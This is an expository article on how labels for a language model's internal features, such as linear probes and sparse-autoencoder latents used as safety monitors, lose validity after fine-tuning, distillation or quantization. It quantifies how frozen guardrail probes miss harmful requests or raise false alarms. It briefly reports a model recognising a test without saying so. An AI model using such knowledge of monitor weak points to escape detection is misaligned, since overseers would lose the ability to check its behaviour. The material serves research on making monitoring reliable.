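# How long labels for a model's internal concepts stay valid as the model is trained, fine-tuned and updated

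## Features, labels and the versions of a model

Interpretability is the part of machine learning that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of the work involves giving human labels, such as "harmful request" or "Golden Gate Bridge", to patterns in the network's internal numbers. A set of these labels is called a concept mapping. Developers and auditors use concept mappings to look for things that a language model's answers may not reveal, such as deception, and some hope to use them to identify a model's goals. They make each mapping on one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but the developer usually continues to change the model afterwards.

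Safety work now relies more on such methods. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect the model's internals directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool, which turns internal states into sentences, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They used it in the pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, where it revealed signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

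### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token passes through a stack of layers. At every layer the model computes a vector, a list of numbers, for every token, and this vector is the activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers. Almost all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not replace the activation it receives but adds to it. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, set this out as a sum, which for a single token comes to

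$$x_{\mathrm{after}} = x_{\mathrm{before}} + F + (A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_n)$$

Here $x_{\mathrm{before}}$ and $x_{\mathrm{after}}$ are the token's activations before and after the layer. $F$ comes from the layer's feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. Each of $A_1$ to $A_n$ comes from an attention head, a component that brings in information from the current and earlier tokens. The running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers take their input from it, so it is a natural place to look for concepts.

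A feature is a pattern in the activations that responds to some property of the input or the coming output. Usually the pattern is a direction. Researchers measure how far an activation points in that direction by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. A large result for a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction means, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), that the model is representing the input as mainly about the bridge.

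The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store concepts as directions. It holds for many concepts but not all. Transformers represent the days of the week on a circle, for instance. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that "this concept is a direction" is a well-defined claim only once researchers specify the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The survey contrasts language models with the universe that physicists study, which stays the same while they collect evidence. Language models get replaced, and support for the hypothesis in one model does not guarantee that it holds in the next.

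### Two ways to attach a label

The older way begins with a concept that a person chooses. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read one property from activations. The researcher collects texts with and without the property, runs them through the model, and saves the activations at one layer. The researcher then fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for activations $x$ from the first group and negative for those from the second. The vector $w$ is the labelled direction. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares the probe with a simpler method, which subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other.

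The usual measure of a probe's quality is its AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so if a probe's scores all drift upwards by the same amount, its AUC stays the same but the probe raises more false alarms at the old threshold.

A person chooses the concept, so it can be slightly off. Lee and colleagues give the example of OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. A label can also be narrower than what the direction represents. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction extracted for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, tracked agreement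 in general. Steering with it, which means pushing the model's activations along the direction while the model runs, also reduced agreement with true statements, by 30% when the prompt had a neutral tone.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the other end. Nobody names a concept beforehand. The SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and people label the entries afterwards. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the equations. For an activation $x$ and dictionary entry $i$,

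$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The encoder row $W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ acts as a detector that determines whether entry $i$ is on, and the decoder column $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ is the entry's direction, a division of labour that Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) spell out in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*. Training minimises the average of

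$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert$$

The first term punishes a bad reconstruction. The second punishes the use of many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

In a made-up example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three entries, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which people have labelled "French text", "medical question" and "user pleased". The encoder rows are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (1, 1), with offsets 0, 0 and −2. For the activation (3, 4), the three detectors give −1, −2 and 5, which ReLU turns into 0, 0 and 5. Five times (0.6, 0.8) is (3, 4), so the reconstruction is exact and the reading is "user pleased". Three times the "French text" direction plus four times the "medical question" direction would also give (3, 4), but with a penalty of 7λ instead of 5λ. The preference for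 the lower penalty pushes the SAE towards entries that each stand for something.

Real dictionaries are far larger. An SAE that the company Goodfire trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 entries, according to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), and the largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million. Researchers commonly use another language model to label the entries. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a procedure in which that model is given ten documents that activate an entry and ten that do not, and proposes a description. Templeton and colleagues judge a label by whether the concept is reliably present in the text when the entry is active, and whether changing the entry's strength changes the behaviour of the model being studied in the way the label suggests.

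Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. A latent is part of the SAE and may or may not correspond to a feature, which is part of the model. About 65% of the latents in the 34-million dictionary never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues say only that their reconstructions explain at least 65% of the variation in the activations, and the remainder, $x - \hat{x}$, has no labels. Researchers train an SAE with the base model frozen, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes, so the dictionary and its labels describe one checkpoint.

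### How a model changes afterwards

An update is any change to the model after researchers have labelled its features. Most updates start from the existing weights. Further pre-training resumes the original training to predict the next token in very large amounts of text, often newer or more specialised text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a much smaller set of example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare answers to the same question, and the model is trained to make the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers use it heavily for mathematics, coding and long tasks that involve tools. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter keeps the original weights fixed and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them, so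 one base model can run with many interchangeable adapters.

Quantization involves no further training. It stores the weights with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, to save memory and time, and the rounding shifts every activation slightly. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may be smaller and may start from unrelated weights, so its activations may differ from the teacher's even when its answers are similar. A company may also replace a model with a successor. Templeton and colleagues labeled features in the fine-tuned form of Claude 3 Sonnet, version 3.0, which Anthropic released in March 2024. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) looked for representations of emotions in a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

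If the successor's activations have a different length, an old probe cannot run on them, because a list of 4,096 weights can't be multiplied by a list of 8,192 numbers. Fine-tuning, adapters and quantization normally leave the length unchanged, so the old probe still returns a score for every token, whether or not the score still means anything. This makes a failed probe easier to miss after these milder updates.

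### Reading a goal from the labels

A goal reading is a claim about what a model pursues, inferred from its labelled features and how they affect its behaviour. For example, the claim "the model acts to please the user" needs a feature for "user pleased" and evidence about what that feature does.

A precise label and the right kind of feature are both hard to get. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates two behaviours that a loose label would merge, agreeing with a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and praising the user excessively. A model can do either without the other. Methods that compare texts with and without a behaviour tend to find a feature that detects the behaviour in the text, but *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) finds that models represent their own future behaviour separately. A feature that activates when a character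 in a novel flatters a king gives an auditor little evidence about whether the model is about to flatter anyone. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about the deception features they found, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

Being able to decode a goal from a model's activations is not enough to establish what the feature does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded the approximate positions of an agent and its target in grid worlds from the agent's activations. But overwriting those activations did not reliably change what the agent did, so evidence that they caused its behaviour was missing.

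Sen Sharma and colleagues both read a model's goals from its internal activity and tested their effect, though the goals were modest. In Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, they found 122 attention heads whose outputs encode the next step of a programming job, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. To read the goal, they added these outputs to a second run of the same model and prompted it to name the operation under way. Three tokens before the relevant code began, the answers agreed with that code, at least in part, more than 90% of the time. To test the effect, they inserted the same outputs into the model's run on a program in another language, and the model carried out at least part of the original operation in about 87% of cases.

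Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried the method on ordinary conversation, using a related model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. In one example, a user says they have had enough of their husband. Before the fine-tuned model begins its answer, its read-out points to drastic action, while the original model's read-out points to milder advice. These are single examples, and they note that the read-outs do not always match what the model goes on to write. Still, one round of fine-tuning was enough to change the read-out. Showing that a model has a standing aim, such as pleasing the user, would take much more evidence than identifying the next step of a program, because the aim would have to appear across many conversations.

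The worry that a goal may not survive a change of concepts is older than large language models. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is a utility function, a rule that gives a value to every state in the agent's model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model, the rule may no longer apply to anything. For example, an agent that must hold a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, cannot apply that goal in a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms. De Blanc proposed mapping the new states to the old ones and valuing each new state by the old states it maps to. In a small test, an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a four-cell corridor learns that there are five cells, and the map correctly matches the new right end to the old one. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and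 said it would not scale to large models. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, credit de Blanc with the first write-up of the problem they know of, and consider how a human could find out what a model knows. In their thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show, and a second component, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. An honest reporter translates the predictor's concepts into human ones, while a bad reporter works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two can give identical answers in training. The honest reporter is also the more fragile of the two, because it might work by checking whether node 38 of the predictor equals node 187, and many changes to the predictor would turn its answers into gibberish. A footnote adds that a revised model of the world that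 keeps the familiar nodes but changes their meaning is as bad as one that drops them, or worse if nobody notices.

The toy dictionary from above can go wrong in this way. Suppose an update turns the model's "user pleased" direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), so that the activation (3, 4) becomes (4, 3). The old detectors now give 1, −5 and 5. "User pleased" still reads 5, by luck, but "French text" reads 1 even though the text contains no French. The SAE's output doesn't show which of these two readings is correct. An auditor who labelled one checkpoint while the company deployed another has the same problem with thousands or millions of latents, and needs to know which labels still hold and for how long.

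## What can change when a model is updated

Any of five changes inside the model may make an old label stop fitting. The feature's direction may have moved, the feature may fire (become active) on different inputs, later layers may use it differently, or it may have disappeared. The update may also have created a new, unlabelled feature that shows up under an old name in the old dictionary. An auditor has to tell these changes apart because a new probe fixes only some of them.

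Direction, firing and use really are separate properties. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare two latents in three ways: by the angle between their directions, by how far they fire on the same inputs, and by how similarly the output changes when each one is removed. They prove that direction and firing can vary independently. Two latents can share a direction exactly and never fire together, or fire in perfect proportion with directions at right angles. The effect on the output depends on both. If everything after the layer is linear, so that a matrix $J$ turns activations into outputs, then

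$$\text{similarity of effect} = \rho \times \cos(J d_1, J d_2), \qquad \rho = \frac{E[f_1 f_2]}{\sqrt{E[f_1^2]\,E[f_2^2]}}$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the directions, $f_1$ and $f_2$ the strengths with which the latents fire, and $E$ an average over inputs. Two latents that never fire together therefore can't count as having the same effect, however close their directions. The proof concerns two dictionaries for one unchanged model. An update can change $d$, $f$ and $J$ all at once.

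### Five kinds of change

A direction moves when the same inputs still activate the feature, with the same effect on the output, but the activations point in a different direction. In the toy dictionary, "user pleased" turned by about 16 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). A researcher can measure the turn by computing the difference-of-averages direction in both checkpoints from the same texts, then finding the angle between the two. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found angles of 17 to 35 degrees for harmful requests. A few very large coordinates can dominate the angle. For one pair of models, the cosine of the angle without rescaling ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were averaged. Tsatsos therefore first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the old model.

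A feature can keep the same direction but fire on different inputs because earlier layers now produce it in different cases. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) give refusal as an example. They trained an SAE on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B, which had only been pre-trained, and applied it unchanged to the chat version. For each version, they picked the 64 latents that fired most strongly on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. Only 5 latents were in both sets, and interventions confirmed that the chat model's set influences refusal.

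The usual test for this change is to run both checkpoints on the same tokens and divide the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. Galichin and colleagues got 0.1 to 0.5 on tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially. A low overlap is ambiguous on its own, since a rotated direction also switches latents on and off. Galichin and colleagues argue against rotation, citing the old dictionary's reconstruction of the chat model's activations, which was only 7 to 9% worse. That result supports the dictionary as a whole, but not any particular label. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) also notes that good reconstruction guarantees nothing about individual features. Checking a single label requires reading the texts that now activate its latent.

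An update can change how later layers use a feature, so that it affects the output differently even though it fires as before and in the same direction. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that further training changed how models' answers used information about whether an AI had written a text, even though probes could detect that information. A probe can't detect this kind of change because it measures only the activations, not how the model uses them. To test for it, researchers can shift both checkpoints' activations by the same amount along the feature's direction and compare the effects on the output.

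A feature disappears when nothing can recover it from the layer any more. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe two routes to this. A feature's vector can shrink, which they call fading, or turn towards the vectors of other features. They measure the damage with a feature's allocated capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{(v_i \cdot v_i)^2}{\sum_j (v_i \cdot v_j)^2}$$

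where $v_i$ is the feature's vector and the sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. Capacity is 1 when the vector is at right angles to all the others. In the toy dictionary, "user pleased" overlaps with both other entries and has a capacity of 0.5. If an update halves its length, its capacity falls to 0.2. Later layers can adapt to a vector that has turned or changed length but kept its full capacity. They cannot restore lost capacity.

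Masip and colleagues trained an image classifier on five tasks in turn, then rebuilt its final step for the older tasks using the features' new directions. Accuracy recovered for the first task but only marginally for the others, which suggests that most of the features for those other tasks had weakened, not just changed direction.

Other reports of disappearance are harder to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and reports that this erased about 80% of the concepts in the old dictionary. But after fine-tuning, the old dictionary reconstructed activations worse than a guess of all zeros, and a dictionary that fits so badly can't be used to tell whether a concept was erased or moved. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*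 uses "concept forgetting" to mean that fine-tuned models become much worse at recognising concepts outside their new task. This loss in behaviour could also occur if a feature is intact but later layers no longer use it.

The update may also create a new feature. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work that found features for tool use and apologies specific to chat models. The old dictionary can give such a feature a false label. Suppose the updated toy model represents "this is a test" as (−3, −3). The three old detectors give 0, 3 and −8, so the dictionary's label is "medical question". Its reconstruction is (0, 3), with a squared error of 45, compared with 18 for a guess of (0, 0). An auditor can look for inputs on which the reconstruction has got worse, then train a new dictionary and search it for entries with no old counterpart. A crosscoder, which learns one shared dictionary for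 several checkpoints, makes that search easier.

One update can cause several of these changes. For example, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* found that fine-tuning repurposed features that the base and fine-tuned models shared, and suppressed features that only the base model had.

### Freezing and refitting the probe

The basic test needs a set of labelled texts and access to both checkpoints. Let $\phi(x)$ be the old model's activation for a text $x$ at some layer, and $\phi'(x)$ the new model's activation at the same layer. Let $h$ be a probe trained on $\phi$, and $h'$ a probe trained afresh on $\phi'$ with the same texts. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, defines the loss of a frozen probe as the change in AUC on the same held-out texts. With the refitted probe added, there are three numbers to compare:

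$$A_{\mathrm{old}} = \mathrm{AUC}(h(\phi)), \qquad A_{\mathrm{frozen}} = \mathrm{AUC}(h(\phi')), \qquad A_{\mathrm{refit}} = \mathrm{AUC}(h'(\phi'))$$

If $A_{\mathrm{frozen}}$ is well below $A_{\mathrm{old}}$ but $A_{\mathrm{refit}}$ is not, the information is still there but its direction has moved. If $A_{\mathrm{refit}}$ is low too, the information is gone from that layer or is no longer linearly encoded. A non-linear probe can help determine which, and a probe on another layer can show whether the model still has the information elsewhere.

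| Change | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction moves | Usually falls | Recovers | Angle between the old and new directions |
| Fires on different inputs | Often falls | May recover by using other features | Texts that now activate the feature |
| Later layers use it differently | No change | No change | Intervention on both checkpoints |
| Disappears | Falls | Stays low | Non-linear probe, other layers |
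| New feature appears | Often no change, sometimes false alarms | Depends on the concept | Reconstruction error, new dictionary |

Duan refitted probes in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, which suggests that the directions had moved. Refitting can also recover only part of the loss. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on code. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and refitting raised it only to 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the loss can't be divided into a part caused by rotation and a part caused by lost information on this basis.

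Recovered accuracy can also be misleading, because a refitted probe uses anything in the activations that helps predict the human label. If the old "harmful request" feature now fires on something else, $h'$ may reach the old accuracy through a different feature, and the result will look like a rotation. The probe may even rely on the wording of the prompts. In Tsatsos's experiment, a classifier given only the text still reached an AUC of 0.73 on test prompts designed to put alarming words in both safe and unsafe requests. A refitted probe should have to beat a text-only baseline like this before anyone concludes that the old concept survived.

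### What a rotation costs

How much accuracy a rotation costs depends on how well separated the two groups were to begin with. Suppose that harmless requests form a round cloud of activations, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and harmful requests form an identical cloud whose centre is a distance $d'$ away. The probe points from one centre to the other. The update then turns the line between the centres by an angle $\theta$ and leaves everything else alone. Along the frozen probe's direction the centres are now only $d'\cos\theta$ apart, and the spread is still 1. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has mean $d'\cos\theta$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, and AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

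$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Tsatsos derives the same relation. The last column of the table below gives the share of harmful requests that the frozen probe detects when its threshold is set to give a 1% false alarm rate.

| Rotation | Frozen AUC, $d' = 1.5$ | Frozen AUC, $d' = 3$ | Harmful requests caught, $d' = 3$ |
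|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.86 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 30° | 0.82 | 0.97 | 61% |
| 60° | 0.70 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1% |

A refitted probe would have the same scores as the top row at any angle. A turn of 30 degrees barely affects the original probe's AUC for the well-separated concept, but the probe misses 39% of harmful requests instead of 25%. When AUC is near 1, a small drop can mean a much larger rise in missed requests, which can matter a good deal to someone who uses the probe as a filter.

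Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so how much separation a frozen probe loses when a concept rotates depends on the direction the concept turns towards. For the same 30-degree turn with $d' = 3$ and equal noise in all directions, the frozen probe keeps 87% of the separation that a refitted probe would get. If the direction the concept turns towards has twice as much noise, the refitted probe gains little by using it, and the frozen probe keeps 96%. If that direction has half as much noise, the frozen probe keeps 65%. Tsatsos's probes kept 88 to 98% after distillation, compared with the 82 to 86% predicted from the angles alone. The update can also change the noise, and the scores may not follow a normal distribution. The formula therefore gives a rough estimate of the loss, but it can't replace measuring the frozen probe.

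### When AUC hides the failure

Now suppose that the update moves every activation by one standard deviation along the probe's direction, without any rotation. AUC stays the same because it doesn't depend on the threshold. But if the deployer set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, for a 1% false alarm rate, it is now only 1.33 standard deviations above the new average, and the false alarm rate rises to about 9%. With $d' = 3$, the share of harmful requests caught also rises, from 75% to 95%. If the shift goes the other way, false alarms nearly vanish, but the probe catches only 37% of harmful requests.

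Actual updates do both. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) saw false alarms rise from 1% to 15% after one update, while AUC fell by less than 0.006. After another update, detection fell from 74% to 37% with almost no change in AUC. A shift alone did not explain most of the larger changes in their data, because the spread of the scores changed too. If the spread in the example above also grows by a fifth, false alarms reach about 13%.

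The same thing can happen inside an SAE, where each detector has an offset that works as a threshold. A common shift can switch a detector on for thousands of texts unrelated to its label, even if its direction has not changed. An auditor can check for this without new labels by keeping a set of ordinary texts and counting how often each detector fires on them before and after the update.

### Splits, merges and labels that were too broad

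The five changes assume that one old feature corresponds to at most one new feature. Suppose that after an update the model treats requests about weapons and requests about fraud differently, and "harmful request" splits into two features at right angles, each 45 degrees from the old direction. If both kinds are equally common and each is 3 standard deviations from harmless requests, the frozen probe's AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.93. Refitting the probe does not help, because the old direction is still the best single direction for detecting both kinds. Two probes, one for each kind, would reach 0.98 each, because the model now makes a finer distinction than before. The basic test would wrongly indicate that the information was lost or is no longer linear.

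Dictionary comparisons have the same problem. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if an old latent splits cleanly into parts, its firing similarity $\rho$ with each part is the square root of that part's share of the old latent's energy (its average squared strength). An even split into two gives 0.71 for both parts, so under a matching rule that requires 0.8, the split would be counted as one lost feature and two new ones. They also model absorption, in which a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific one is active. For example, a "harmful request" latent might stop firing on weapons requests because a "weapons" latent now covers them, so anyone who watches only the general latent will miss those requests.

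In a merge, two features come to share one direction. If agreement with the user merges with praise of the user, the old probe for agreement may still separate agreeing texts from neutral ones well. But it fails on texts that praise the user while disagreeing, and a test set without such texts will not show the problem. To detect partial merges, Suvorikova and colleagues calculate how much of each latent's energy goes to each latent in the other dictionary. In one small model, they compared two latents, from separately trained dictionaries, that both fired on words such as "mom" and "dad". One-to-one matching would have treated them as the same feature, but while almost 99% of the first latent's energy went to the second, this made up only 55% of the second's total.

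Sometimes a label was already wrong before the update. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then tested them on harmless prompts that sound harmful. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of these prompts on the base models, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. On the distilled successors, the same probes flagged 38 to 68%. An auditor who first tried such prompts after the update would see only the higher figures and might blame the update for all the false positives. Running the same prompts on the old checkpoint, if it is still available, shows how much the update added.

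## Telling a changed model from a changed dictionary

To find out what an update did to a model's features, an auditor can train a new SAE on the new checkpoint and look for the old latents in it. Many will be missing, but some would be missing even if the model had not changed, because SAE training starts from random weights and two runs on the same model produce different dictionaries. To measure this effect, the auditor trains two SAEs on the old checkpoint, with the same data and settings but different random seeds (numbers that fix the starting weights), and counts how many latents match. A match rate between checkpoints is evidence of change only if it falls clearly below this baseline.

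### Matching two dictionaries

The entries of a dictionary have no natural order, so latent 812 in one run has no particular relation to latent 812 in another. To compare two dictionaries, researchers first compute the cosine of the angle between every decoder direction in one and every decoder direction in the other. They then use the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents one to one so that the sum of the cosines is as large as possible. Finally, they count the pairs whose cosine exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

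Suppose a second run on the toy model finds the directions in the top row below. The table gives the cosines.

| | B1 (0.28, 0.96) | B2 (1, 0) | B3 (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French text" (1, 0) | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| "Medical question" (0, 1) | 0.96 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| "User pleased" (0.6, 0.8) | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The matching with the highest total, 2.36, pairs "French text" with B3, "medical question" with B1 and "user pleased" with B2. The first two pairs pass the threshold, but the third does not, so "user pleased" counts as lost. A simpler rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbour and allows several latents to share one, and under that rule all three match. The choice of rule makes little difference in large dictionaries, where *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two rules gave nearly identical sets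 of matched latents. The threshold is also much stricter in high dimensions than in two, because two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035.

### How far two runs agree on one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran the control with a stricter rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched latents by encoder rows as well as by decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both methods paired it with the same latent at a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them on Pythia 160M, a small open model, and SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30% on Llama 3 8B. Even when they compared one Pythia SAE with eight others, about 35% of its latents had no match in any of the eight.

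Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.87 out of 1, but the latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. An auditor can therefore lose an accurate label just by retraining the SAE.

The baseline varies widely with the settings. Many of these experiments use TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ strongest latents on each token and switch off the rest, instead of using the penalty $\lambda$. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary or $k$ grows, and rises with longer training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents at each of three values of $k$, on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. They called a latent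 stable if its decoder direction had a match in both other runs. The share of stable latents was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. Most latents at $k = 256$ never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026) also used layer 3 of Pythia-70M in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, but with a dictionary twice as large and a different training recipe. Fewer than 10% of their standard latents had a decoder match, and fewer than 2% passed Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), however, reports an average match rate of 93% for a dictionary of only 15 latents. So an auditor can't take a baseline from the literature and has to measure it with the settings used for the comparison.

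Those settings include the SAEs' training text. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on five text collections and found that 26 to 59% of latents were shared between pairs. If an auditor trains the old dictionary on web text and the new one on chat logs, some labeled latents will be missing from the new one for that reason alone.

### Which latents come back

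An average match rate does not tell an auditor which labels to trust. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore estimated a rate for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, and for each latent $i$ in one run computed

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a direction at cosine} \geq 0.7 \text{ to } d_i}{95}$$

About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of them.

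Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents from the reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable latents damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose because unstable latents fire less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface forms. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Labels used in goal readings usually describe broader meanings, so they may be more likely to belong to stable latents, but an auditor would have to check each one.

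An unstable latent can still be meaningful. If the model uses a plane to represent a group of related properties, two runs may describe that plane with different pairs of axes, one rotated from the other, and reconstruct the activations equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs lay in similar subspaces, even though the individual directions rarely matched. They also built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which shared a plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 reappeared in almost every run. This shows that shared planes can cause instability, though not that they cause all of it in real models. When individual latents fail to match between checkpoints, comparing the subspaces they span may still show that little has changed.

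Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few latents were stable there, but automatic descriptions could still score well. A high-scoring description is therefore weak evidence that a latent corresponds to anything the model has learned.

Training dozens of SAEs on a large model takes a lot of compute, but Lim and colleagues could predict much of the result from one run. Using six statistics of a single dictionary, their classifier separated stable from unstable latents with an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. The best single statistic was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, with an AUC of 0.816. Crowded latents were more stable, contrary to what the researchers expected.

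Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the median for second-best matches was at most 0.03. This suggests the result was not an artefact of latents in crowded regions passing the threshold by matching a neighbour of their true counterpart. The classifier must be trained on several runs on at least one model. When Lim and colleagues moved it from Pythia-70M to GPT-2, its AUC fell to 0.772, and reaching that required rescaling the statistics for the new model. Their runs also all received the data in the same order, which probably raised the match rates.

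A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what a feedforward block does to its input. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and checked which latents appeared in both runs and which of those matched a single neuron (one unit of the feedforward block). With 32,000 latents, the two runs shared 9,800, of which 7,600 were neurons. With a million latents, they shared 22,000, of which 10,500 were neurons. A dictionary about 32 times as large produced little more than twice as many reproducible latents. In most of their TopK set-ups, more than half of the shared latents were single neurons, which an auditor can find without training a dictionary. In another type of transcoder, many shared latents were not neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study SAEs on the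 residual stream.

### A match in direction may not be a match in effect

Latents that share a direction can fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how much this matters in two image models. Li removed a latent, recorded the change in the model's output, then removed its match from another run's dictionary instead. The pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed, and none did when Li shuffled the partners. In the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed.

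A cheaper check compares what the two latents add to the activations at their own layer. Relative to the first latent's contribution, the squared difference is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

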